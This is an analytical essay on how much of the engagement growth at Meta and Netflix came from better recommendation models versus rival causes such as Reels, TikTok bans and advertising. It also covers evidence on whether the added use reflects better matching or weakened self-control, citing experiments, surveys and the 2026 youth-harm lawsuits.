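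## How much of the growth came from the models

In the years when Meta credited AI for rising use of its apps, it was also adding a video format, gaining users and dubbing videos into more languages. Working out what the models contributed starts with everything that total time depends on:

total time = N × t(M, O, I, C, S)

N is the number of users and t is the average time each spends. That average depends on the ranking model (M), the objective (O), the interface (I), the supply of content (C) and what other people are doing on the platform (S). The interface includes features such as autoplay, endless scroll and full-screen video. Economists call the influence of other users a network effect. Rivals, phones and mobile networks also matter, although no platform controls them.

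### Why the shares depend on the order

Dividing the growth among its causes is difficult because the number of minutes each one adds depends on the others. The earlier example of a model choosing the best item from a pool shows this. The figures are the expected appeal of the top-scoring item, in standard deviations above the average item.

| | 100 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Old model (correlation 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.93 |
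| New model (correlation 0.6) | 1.50 | 2.31 |

Suppose a platform adopts the new model and the larger pool in the same year, and appeal rises by 1.06. The model accounts for 0.25 of that rise (24%) if we count it first, and 0.38 (36%) if we count the pool first. Both answers are correct, and they differ because the better model adds more appeal when the pool is larger.

One solution is the Shapley value, which averages a cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be introduced. Here it gives the model 30% of the credit. With six causes there are 720 orders, and the calculation requires knowing the engagement that each of the 64 combinations of old and new versions would have produced. No platform has tried more than a few of these combinations. Even a complete calculation would only be a fair way to split the credit, because no true share exists.

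What experiments can answer is narrower: how much engagement changes when one cause changes and the rest stay as they are today.

### Netflix with older recommenders

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) makes the closest direct comparison of model generations. It estimates how viewing on Netflix would change if the company went back to older methods.

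They began with a statistical model of what people choose, fitted to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US subscribers in early 2025. Each day, a person watches one of about 7,000 titles or nothing. The appeal of title j to person i on day t is:

uᵢⱼₜ = Aᵢₜ·Bⱼ + βⱼ + chance

Aᵢₜ summarizes the person's tastes and is computed from what they have watched. Bⱼ holds the title's factors, as in matrix factorization. The bonus βⱼ applies only if Netflix recommends the title that day, and its size depends on the title's position on the page.

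Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, which makes it hard to tell how much viewing the recommendations cause. Zielnicki and colleagues therefore compared people who had similar profiles in the system but received different recommendations. Those differences arise partly because Netflix varies some recommendations at random to learn from the results. They checked their result against a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed more of some kinds of title and fewer of others. Their model's predicted shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

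They then simulated three replacements for the current recommender:

| Recommender | Engagement (current system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Current system | 100 |
| Matrix factorization | 96 |
| Most popular titles, the same for everyone | 88 |
| Random titles | 84 |

Engagement here is the chance that a person watches anything on a given day. In the simulation, moving from a popularity list to matrix factorization raises engagement by 8 points, and everything Netflix has added since raises it by another 4. The popularity list uses no personal data, so the 12% loss from using it in place of the current system is also an estimate of what personal data contribute to the choice of titles. People in the simulation could still search and resume a series they had started.

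### Targeting and exposure

Zielnicki and colleagues measured how much effect, if any, a Netflix recommendation has beyond putting a title in front of someone. They compared the chance that a person watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average person watches it without a recommendation.

An average person has a 1% chance of watching a particular documentary without a recommendation and a 2% chance with one. The people to whom Netflix recommends it have a 6% chance without the recommendation and an 11% chance with it. Of the ten points between 1% and 11%, five are selection, because these people were already more likely to watch. One point is exposure, the effect a recommendation has on an average person. The other four are targeting, the additional effect the recommendation has on the people the system chose.

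Those numbers are invented, but the shares at Netflix were similar, at 51% selection, 7% exposure and 42% targeting. Recommendations cause only the exposure and targeting parts, and targeting makes up 86% of their total. Under matrix factorization, exposure mattered nearly as much as targeting.

However, the targeting share depends partly on the model's formula. The bonus βⱼ is the same for every user, so a recommendation multiplies everyone's odds of watching a title by roughly the same factor. Doubling the odds adds about one percentage point for someone with a 1% chance of watching and about five for someone with a 6% chance. The formula therefore makes well-matched people respond more strongly, and the model can't show whether some of them are unusually easy to persuade.

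The 4% loss comes from a simulation, not from observing people use Netflix with the old recommender. Zielnicki and colleagues simulated that recommender with a plain, untuned version of matrix factorization. Rendle and colleagues found that tuning can noticeably improve that method, so the true loss could be smaller. It could also be larger, because the simulation assumes that people would keep trusting the recommendations after they got worse. Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimates are probably too low for that reason. Everyone on their team worked for Netflix, one as a paid contractor and the rest as employees.

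### Two months of improvements

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) provides a second measurement, from one of Netflix's periodic holdout experiments. For 60 days from February 2025, some of 8.5 million subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, while others received each new change. By the end, the updated recommender had raised viewing hours by 0.37% and days with any viewing by 0.21%.

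The paper notes that the 0.21% gain from two months is about a twentieth of the 4% from a decade of progress. But at that rate, Netflix would have gained about 13% over ten years. Either those two months were unusually productive, the simulation understates the decade's progress, or later improvements partly replace earlier ones, as with launch gains in general.

Even this test mixes better models with a changed objective. The changes included new network designs, better inputs, and a change to the objective that gave new weights to user actions such as plays and thumbs-up ratings.

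The gain depended on the catalog. Recommendations moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly toward moderately popular ones, and viewing followed. Aridor and colleagues explain that Netflix already matched the biggest hits to viewers reliably, and that the most obscure titles still generate too little data to be matched well. A service with only a few dozen hits would have gained much less from the same engineering.

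### Larger effects from other causes

Much of the best evidence on rival causes became public through a lawsuit, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta does not hold an illegal monopoly, and described several of the company's internal experiments in his ruling. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, who had worked for Meta on the case, reported others in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (2026).

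| Change | Compared with | Difference in time spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram adds Reels | Users without Reels | Almost 50% more | District Court |
| Facebook shows 20% more, or 20% fewer, friends' posts | Normal feed | Virtually none | District Court |
| Facebook shows no advertisements | Normal advertising | 7% more; 9% more in January 2023 | District Court; Goodman and colleagues |
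| Instagram shows no advertisements | Normal advertising | 4% more | Goodman and colleagues |
| India bans TikTok (after nine months) | Weighted average of similar countries | Facebook up over 60%, against no change; Instagram up 150%, against about 25% | District Court |
| TikTok goes offline in the US for half a day | Same hours on earlier weekends | Instagram up 58% or 72%, Facebook up 10% or 12%, depending on the data | District Court |

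Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that Reels had by far the largest effect of anything Meta had tested in his 17 years at the company. People with Reels also opened Instagram over 10% more often. Matching that increase would take about 64 ranking releases like the record one of July 2026, which added 0.15% to sessions.

The interface accounts for only part of this gain. Reels brought full-screen video, a huge new supply of clips from strangers and a recommender to choose among them. The share credited to the recommender depends heavily on whether it is added before the other changes or removed after them. A better model for ranking friends' photos, without Reels, might have added a few percent. But if Reels lost its recommender and kept everything else, people would see more or less random clips, and most of the gain would probably vanish. The test also doesn't isolate the effect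 of autoplay or endless scroll. To do that, Instagram would have to show some people the same recommended clips but make them tap to start each one.

India's TikTok ban is the clearest case of growth without a better model. Within nine months, Indians had doubled their time on Instagram relative to the comparison countries. Instagram also introduced Reels during 2020, so the ban may not explain all of the later rise if India got Reels earlier than those countries did. But Facebook use was up by more than 20% within two weeks of the ban, before new features could have had much effect.

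Advertising, by contrast, reduces engagement. Facebook's advertisements reduce use by about two minutes per person per day, which is at least as large a percentage drop as Netflix would see if it went back to the recommender technology of ten years earlier. A platform that improves its models while adding advertisements could therefore show flat engagement, even though the better models would have raised it on their own.

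The District Court gave six reasons why Facebook and Instagram turned into apps for watching strangers' videos. Smartphone ownership among Americans rose from 35% in 2011 to 91% in 2024. Mobile data became faster and cheaper. AI became able to find an appealing video among billions. People's friend lists became outdated, TikTok arrived, and posting in public went out of fashion. Better models are one of these reasons, and they would have had little effect on the phone networks of 2011.

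The decline in posting also left the models with fewer friends' posts to rank. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the share of friends' posts was shrinking because there were too few of them, and the ranking algorithm was an unlikely cause. By January 2025, content from friends accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Some of the growth in recommended video therefore made up for a decline in friends' posts that would have happened without more capable models.

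### Changing the objective

In 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favor exchanges between friends, accepting that people would spend less time there. This was close to the reverse of YouTube's earlier switch from clicks to watch time. Time spent did fall, but Facebook was also showing fewer viral videos around then.

The cut in viral videos seems the more likely cause of the two changes. When Facebook later raised or lowered the amount of friends' content by 20%, time spent hardly changed. People were posting less by then, so the test doesn't reproduce the conditions of 2018. Still, it suggests that people care less about the share of friends' posts than about whether entertaining video is available.

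In either case, the fall in time spent is not evidence of how good Facebook's models were. A stronger model optimizing for the new objective would have produced more comments between friends and possibly reduced viewing even further.

### When an A/B test misreads a full launch

All these comparisons between groups of users assume that what happens to one group doesn't affect the other. On a social platform it usually does, a problem statisticians call interference.

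Suppose a better ranking model raises viewing by 1% for anyone who has it. Video makers get more views and post more, which would raise everyone's viewing by another 0.5% if the whole platform had the model. A test on half of users produces half as many extra posts, which reach both groups equally. Viewing rises by 1.25% in the test group and 0.25% in the control group, so the test shows a gain of 1%, although a full launch would raise viewing by 1.5%.

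Friends have a similar effect. If each person's use rises by a fraction s of any rise in other people's use, a direct gain of d eventually grows to:

x = d + s·x, so x = d/(1 − s)

If s is 0.2, a direct gain of 1% becomes 1.25%. This is a simple form of what Goodman and colleagues call a social multiplier. They include one in their analysis because a whole network may respond more to advertising than a small group does.

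Interference can also make a test overstate the gain from a launch. If people would spend 30 minutes a day on an Instagram that had never had Reels, and 40 minutes with Reels, the real gain would be 33%. But suppose many creators stopped posting photos and made clips instead once Reels launched. The control group, who can't see the clips, would have a duller feed and might spend only 27 minutes, so the test would show a gain of 48%. Nobody has shown that this happened in Meta's test, but one would expect it in a holdout from a feature that reorganizes the whole platform.

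The models can also interfere with each other, as the two versions of GRU4Rec did when each learned from responses to the other's recommendations. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) addresses this kind of interference.

Platforms have tried to measure effects on creators directly. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that tests on viewers are relatively easy, but tests on creators are hard because creators compete for the same viewers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes how Kwai, a short-video app, tested a system that finds viewers for newly uploaded videos. The test split viewers and creators into groups together, and its main measure was the number of creators active each day.

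Such a split keeps the groups apart but leaves each with fewer videos to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) examines this drawback. In the example with 10,000 items, halving the pool lowers the appeal of the best pick by about 4%. The reduction affects both groups equally, so the comparison stays fair, but it describes a smaller platform than the real one.

For small ranking changes, then, ordinary tests are more likely to understate the benefit than overstate it, because the response of creators and friends mostly helps both the treatment and control groups. This suggests that the models contributed somewhat more than their launch gains imply. The winner's curse biases launch gains upward, however, and no published test shows which bias is larger.

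### Whether the extra time comes from rivals

If a better feed leads someone to spend ten more minutes a day on Instagram, they spend ten fewer minutes on something else. Two kinds of experiment have measured what people do with the time they free up when they use an app less.

Aridor (2025), in *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, used software to block Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. They switched to several kinds of app and, to a substantial degree, to activities away from screens. The sample was 366 students, so the estimates are imprecise.

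Goodman and colleagues ran a larger experiment in June 2023. They offered Facebook and Instagram users with Android phones $4 for each hour they cut from their use of one app, and recorded what they did on their phones instead. Users paid to use Facebook less spent 56 fewer minutes a day on it than the control group. For Instagram, the difference was 35 minutes.

| Where the time went | From Facebook | From Instagram |
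|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39% | 29% |
| YouTube | 8% | 19% |
| TikTok | 5% | 10% |
| Meta's other app | 5% | 13% |
| Web browser | 10% | 18% |
| Games | 14% | 3% |

The remainder went to other apps. "Off the phone" includes television and computers, so the off-phone share overstates the time people moved away from screens. The share is also uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 21% to 58% for Facebook and about zero to 59% for Instagram.

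If time shifts in the same proportions when Instagram use rises as when it falls, roughly three of every ten extra minutes on Instagram come from time off the phone and most of the rest from other apps, including more than one minute from Facebook. That is a big assumption, because someone paid by researchers to give up most of their Instagram time has to fill half an hour, while a slightly better feed might just delay bedtime by two minutes.

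Meta estimated in 2021 that Facebook users who adopted TikTok spent 17% to 26% less time on Facebook as a result. Because rivals improve too, some of a company's improvements only keep it from losing users' time to them. These improvements would still show up as gains in an A/B test, because the test compares users with and without the change while both groups have the same competing apps available.

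### Total time on social media

If better models were steadily drawing people away from the rest of life, total time on social media should have kept rising, other things being equal. In the largest survey, the research company GWI analyzed the habits of 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries for the Financial Times and found that time on social media peaked in 2022, according to The Irish Times' *Has social media finally peaked* (2025). The average had since dropped by nearly 10%, to 2 hours 20 minutes a day, according to MediaCat's *Social media consumption ‘peaked in 2022’*. The end of pandemic lockdowns does not explain the decline, because usage had risen and fallen smoothly over more than a decade.

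The United States may have been an exception. FlowingData's *Passed peak social media, maybe* (2025) reports that use in North America still seemed to be rising. But a survey by S&P Global (2025) found that American adults' daily use fell from 2.7 hours in 2023 to 2.4 hours in the third quarter of 2025, while use among Generation Z adults rose from 4.5 hours to 5.1. Surveys like these rely on people's estimates of their own habits, and here they disagree on whether use rose or fell, so none of them is strong evidence on its own.

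They also differ in what they count. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), which covers a survey of Britain and the US, gives 1 hour 46 minutes a day for social media and lists YouTube separately at 1 hour 35 minutes. PPC Land's *Social media reaches 68.7% of global population* gives more than two and a half hours for social and video platforms together. If people leave Facebook for YouTube, a survey that excludes YouTube records a decline in social media use even though those people are still watching recommended videos.

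The number of users has kept growing. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* reports 4.8% more social media identities in October 2025 than a year earlier. If time per person was falling by 3% to 5% a year, as GWI's figures suggest, total hours were roughly flat. New users may also spend less time than established ones, which would lower the average.

Better models may still have helped hold people's attention. Without them, time spent might have fallen faster as the novelty of social media wore off or streaming services improved. People who already spend two or three hours a day on these apps also have less free time left to add. But the decline covers the years in which companies moved to generative recommenders and reported repeated gains, so those gains can't be added together to estimate growth in total time.

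In the US, there is a similar gap between Meta's figures and outside forecasts. EMARKETER forecasts in *How TikTok and YouTube helped Meta beat FTC antitrust case* that American adults' combined time on Facebook and Instagram will stay at 38 minutes a day through 2027, although Meta has reported double-digit growth in the US. Meta measures its own users' activity, while EMARKETER estimates an average for adults, which excludes teenagers. That difference might explain some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain several years of double-digit growth.

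## Better matching or weaker self-control

A well-run experiment can show that a better model made people spend more time on an app, but not whether they were glad they did. The two main explanations for such a gain are better matching and weaker self-control. With better matching, the system finds things people value more, so they would choose to spend more time even if they decided in advance. With weaker self-control, the system finds things people consume even though, on reflection, they would rather not.

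Let x be the time a person spends on an app and x* the time they would have chosen beforehand. The self-control share of their use is (x − x*)/x. Someone who plans to spend 40 minutes a day and spends 50 has a share of 20%. Suppose a new model raises the 50 minutes to 55. If the person would now choose 44 minutes, the share is still 20%, and they want four of the five extra minutes. If they would still choose 40, the share rises to 27%, and they want none of the extra minutes.

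*Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), applies the same test to design features. It calls a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend.

### A model with two selves

A guest at a party finishes a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may have wanted more chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that platforms are in the host's position even when they want to please people, because platforms see what people consume but not what those people wish they had consumed.

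In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of each visit, and the reflective self's preferences count as the person's real ones. The person sees items one at a time, each worth v on average to the reflective self. The same time spent elsewhere is worth W. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, called the span. With probability p, called moreishness, the item tempts the impulsive self to move on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to leave.

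A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the person sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the person stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps moving on, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W for each. The expected length and value of a visit are:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

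If the value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

The table uses invented numbers, with W set to 1. At the start, a visit has five wanted items and one unwanted item.

| Recommender | p | q | v | Items per visit | Unwanted share | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 6 | 17% | 4 |
| Better at finding lasting interests | 0.50 | 0.86 | 2.0 | 8 | 13% | 6 |
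| Better at finding "one more" clips | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 8 | 38% | 2 |
| Same, with more valuable clips | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.4 | 8 | 38% | 4 |
| Longest visits possible by raising p alone | 0.83 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 10 | 50% | 0 |

Better prediction could produce either the second or the third row. A model that learns a person's lasting interests raises q, and one that learns which clip will keep the person from putting the phone down raises p. An A/B test would show visits a third longer in either case, but the value of a visit rises by half when q rises and falls by half when p rises.

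The last row matters most for stronger optimizers. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that produces the longest visits has zero value for the person. If the platform goes slightly past that setting, the reflective self quits "cold turkey", so engagement would climb steadily and then collapse. More often, moreish items are also more enjoyable, as in the fourth row. The unwanted share in that row is more than double its starting value, but the person is no worse off.

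People can also spend more time on an app without any lapse in self-control. Someone who wants to fix a dripping tap may watch a ten-part series because the app didn't offer the two-minute video that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if no content is very hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally valuable. Few large video apps seem likely to meet both conditions.

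The model proves that better prediction can lower welfare, but it is not evidence that this has happened. It also assumes that people know roughly what a visit will be worth to them. If they underestimate how long they will stay, they could keep visiting an app that makes them worse off.

### Estimates of unwanted use

The best-known estimate of the self-control share comes from Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), the research paper behind the brief. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of those two platforms, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

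The researchers randomly offered some participants a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override it immediately. Nobody paid them to use the tool, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them to the end. Over 12 weeks, the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. People who were already spending as long as they wanted on these apps would have little reason to do that.

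In a separate random assignment, the researchers paid some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. This suggests that use is partly habit, so a lapse in self-control makes later lapses more likely.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed 22 of those minutes. The other 26 are the model's estimate of the use added by habits that years of lapses would build up. That estimate depends on assumptions such as a straight-line relation between price and demand. The participants had chosen to join a study of phone use, but reweighting the sample to resemble the US population raised the overall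 estimate.

Participants varied widely around the average. According to the 2026 brief, self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The study's main limitation as evidence about better models is that 31% is a share of all use, and the minutes a new ranking model adds may be quite different from the average minute. A person might endorse their first half hour on Instagram and regret most of what comes after, in which case a model that mainly lengthens visits would add mostly unwanted time. The study also didn't vary the recommender. Some of the 48 minutes probably came from notifications or boredom and would have remained under an older model.

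Short videos have become much more common since 2020, and a newer estimate for them is higher. Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Renjie Bao, an economist at Princeton, on an American app that sells serial dramas in one-minute episodes. Bao inferred how much people planned to watch from the top-ups they bought, since the price per unit varied with the size of the top-up. Paying users watched 82.1% more than they had intended, so about 45% of their viewing was unplanned.

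Bao explains this by the length of the episodes. Temptation lasts an estimated 11.2 minutes on average. Someone deciding whether to start a two-hour film is therefore mostly deciding how to spend time after the temptation has passed, whereas a one-minute episode ends while the viewer is still tempted and faces the same decision again. In *Just One More Clip*, a talk on the same research, Bao (2026) calls this a small unit of commitment. The mechanism doesn't require a recommender, because the next item is the next episode. Self-control problems on short-video apps could therefore be severe, and could have grown with the format, even if better ranking contributed nothing.

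*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) tracked people's social media sessions with phones and smartwatches and found that the gap between intended and actual use explained regret about twice as strongly as session length did. Regret was also greater when the session displaced something the person valued, such as sleep. Long sessions are not necessarily a problem, so a platform that wanted to know whether its latest model was adding time that users welcome would learn more by asking them about their plans than by counting minutes.

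### What people say they want to see

Another approach compares what people engage with, which economists call revealed preference, to what they say they want, or stated preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this for Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the first ten posts the ranked feed would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

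People rated the ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher, about the difference between the 50th and 52nd percentiles. Among political posts, they rated the ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed also contained angrier posts and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24 standard deviations), and its posts left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

Ranking greatly increased how much people used Twitter but hardly increased how much they said they wanted each post. We would expect this if ranking worked largely through impulse, but it isn't proof. The answers had only three levels ("yes", "indifferent" and "no"), so they couldn't distinguish a post someone loved from one they merely approved of. The chronological posts were also hard to improve on, because they all came from accounts people had chosen to follow.

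Later studies have found wider gaps. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds to their own liking, and these feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The participants said they preferred high-quality sources but engaged with them no more than with others. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that ranking people's feeds by values they had chosen produced an order uncorrelated with the platform's.

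These studies show that engagement ranking doesn't match what people say they want, but they don't establish that people regret what they get. Someone asked to arrange a news feed may arrange it for the reader they would like to be. Answers also depend on the question. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms often get quite different results from asking "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?"

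Following people's considered preferences doesn't always make a feed kinder, either. Milli and colleagues built a feed from the posts each person said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same.

Whether a recommender should follow a user's stated or revealed preferences depends partly on whom it serves. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) presents this as a choice between two selves within the same user, which makes following stated preferences less paternalistic than it may sound. If users chose a system at sign-up, the self making the choice would pick the one that served its own goals.

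### Turning personalization off

The most direct evidence about recommenders comes from experiments that removed personalization and looked for signs of compulsive use. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers paid one group to turn off personalization for four weeks and another to stop using the app. Afterwards, the group without personalization used Douyin significantly less than the control group and reported working or studying more efficiently. The group that had quit returned to its usual level of use, and its mental health scores fell.

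*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week test with 612 people in the European Union, where the law lets people turn off TikTok's personalization. Turning it off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health.

Both results fit either explanation, weaker self-control or better matching. People find it easier to put down a duller feed, just as they are less likely to overeat at a bad restaurant. To tell the explanations apart, the researchers would have needed to know how much time people wanted to spend on each version. If people without personalization wanted 20 minutes a day and spent 22, while those with it wanted 40 and spent 50, personalization would have added 20 minutes of wanted time and 8 minutes of unwanted time.

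When a recommender is trained on engagement, attempts to reduce use can also increase it. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's "sleep reminder" campaign, which was meant to reduce late-night use. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo's explanation is that the campaign made the system show content it would not normally have tried, people liked that content, and the system learned to recommend more of it. The system had no way to represent a user's wish to go to bed, although nobody designed it to keep people awake.

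### When everyone would rather leave

People can also use an app without any lapse of self-control and still wish it didn't exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with American college students, using real money.

The figures in their summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), come from more than 1,000 students. TikTok users would pay an average of $55 to keep their own access for four weeks, or $39 if fewer other students on campus were using it. But they would also pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for four weeks for everyone on campus, including themselves. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, that average rose to $43. When asked why they used something they would rather nobody had, students most often mentioned fear of missing out.

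The $55 and the $24 are consistent because the first measures being on TikTok against being the one person who isn't, while the second measures a campus with TikTok against a campus without it. A better recommender could raise the first figure by giving friends more videos to talk about, which would make staying away lonelier. Retention would rise and each student's decision to stay would be sensible, yet they could all be worse off.

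This limits what the self-control share can measure, because the time people would choose in advance depends on what everyone else is doing. However, Bursztyn and colleagues measured the value of whole platforms to one group of heavy users and didn't vary the ranking, so their results can't show whether better models have made the trap worse.

### Long-run quality experiments

If people come to resent an app that feeds them junk, they should eventually use it less, and a long enough experiment should detect this. Two cases fit that pattern, though both became public only second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2017 book in which YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow describes what happened when YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group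 that still had the old ranking.

In the other case, Facebook tested a feed with fewer quality terms, which made people more active after a month but less active after two years. These results suggest that part of a short-term engagement gain can come from content people don't value. They also give a platform a commercial reason to remove such content, provided it runs long tests. But people may have grown bored with tabloid videos without ever regretting them, so the recovery isn't a direct measure of self-control.

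Retention is also a weak safeguard. In the two-selves example, the person keeps coming back as the value of a visit falls from 4 to 2, and stops only when it drops below zero. Habit would make them even slower to leave. A long holdout can therefore detect content bad enough to drive people away, but not content that leaves them somewhat worse off while they keep returning.

### The case for better matching

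Meta interprets the rise in reshares and time spent after its largest Reels release as a sign of better matching. The rise in reshares is stronger evidence for this than the rise in time spent. Sending a video to a friend takes effort and reveals the sender's taste, so it is probably more deliberate than continuing to watch. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organized also thought that effortful responses predict long-term retention better than passive ones.

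The same participants gave a reason for doubt, since several had found that posts with more reshares tended to be of lower quality, especially after long chains of sharing. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. That pattern was strongest for politics and health, and Reels is mostly entertainment, so Meta may still be right. It could strengthen its case by publishing how people whose videos were chosen by the new model rated them, and how long those people had meant to watch.

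Defenders can also point to the overall benefit to users. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across all American social media users, while estimates of the benefit to consumers run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for a single platform. A person can spend too long on something and still be much better off for having it. But these estimates of the benefit hold other people's use fixed, and Bursztyn and colleagues showed that an apparent benefit can become a loss when that assumption is dropped. The estimates also value whole platforms, so they don't measure whether a particular improvement in ranking was worth having.

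Evidence from shopping supports the better-matching defense more directly. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues found that personalized rankings made consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list shown to everyone, although the gains were uneven. But shoppers have to pay for each choice, so the result may not carry over to video, where watching more takes only time.

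Platforms also try to learn what people want on reflection. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already surveyed users about individual posts, and several had trained models to predict the answers. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' answers. That accounts for only about 4% of the variation, so the predictions add little information about users' reflective preferences to the value function. Better models could change this. In Netflix's scaling results, larger models had more room to improve at predicting lasting tastes than at predicting the next choice. If other platforms trained their models to predict lasting tastes, scale might improve matching more than it increases temptation.

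### The youth-harm trials of 2026

American courts took up a version of this question in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case, *K.G.M. v. Meta et al.*, was the first of thousands of social media addiction lawsuits to reach trial. Bao's talk describes its central question as "welfare losses vs. high demand", which is another form of the choice between weaker self-control and better matching.

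A larger case then went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. In 2023, 29 states had sued Meta, alleging that it built endless scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms specifically to maximize how long children stayed, according to TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial*. Meta settled on August 26, 2026, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. The settlement was $17 billion according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), and up to $18 billion according to TechSpot. Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reported. It still faces other lawsuits over harm to young people, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

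Neither outcome shows whether better models weaken self-control. A negligence verdict concerns whether a company took reasonable care and whether its failure harmed a particular plaintiff. Jurors can find the company liable without deciding how much of the harm came from ranking rather than notifications or endless scroll, or whether the plaintiff would have fared better with the recommender of five years earlier. The settlement ended the states' case before any verdict, and a company may pay to avoid the risk of a larger loss, or of its chief executive's testimony, whatever the facts.

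The plaintiffs were also concerned with children, about whom the experiments provide little evidence. Allcott and colleagues studied adults with an average age of 34. They suspect that teenagers have greater self-control problems, but they can't show this with their data.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured whether the share of use caused by self-control problems rises as the recommender improves. The 31% from 2020 is for ordinary users of six kinds of app and includes the effects of habit. The 45% implied by Bao's recent estimate is for paying customers of a drama service and compares viewing with a plan. The two figures would probably have differed just as much if the researchers had collected both in the same month, so the gap between them is not good evidence of a trend.

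A platform could measure the change by combining two experiments it already knows how to run. It would randomly assign people to either the current ranking model or one from several years ago, with the same objective and pool of content. Within each group, it would offer half the people a tool for setting limits in advance, like the one Allcott and colleagues used.

Suppose people with the old model spend 50 minutes a day without the limit-setting tool and 40 with it, and people with the new model spend 55 without it. If the new model only matches better, people should set looser limits and spend about 44 minutes with the tool. If it only weakens self-control, they should still spend 40. If daily use has a standard deviation of 50 minutes, each of the four groups would need about 5,600 people for this 4-minute difference to be three times the standard error. Studying a single launch that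 adds 1% to time spent, rather than the 10% in this example, would require groups 100 times as large, which only the biggest platforms could manage.

The test would have to last for months, so that people could learn what the new feed was worth to them before setting limits. Satisfaction surveys would be a poor substitute. When Facebook changed its feed in 2018 to favor exchanges between friends, a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new feed and a six-month holdout group, even though the change was much bigger than a typical launch. The limits could also mislead if a recommender had changed what people want, as reinforcement learning did in simulations. The limits people set would then partly reflect what the recommender had already shown them.

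## Whether the gains support extrapolation to stronger exploits

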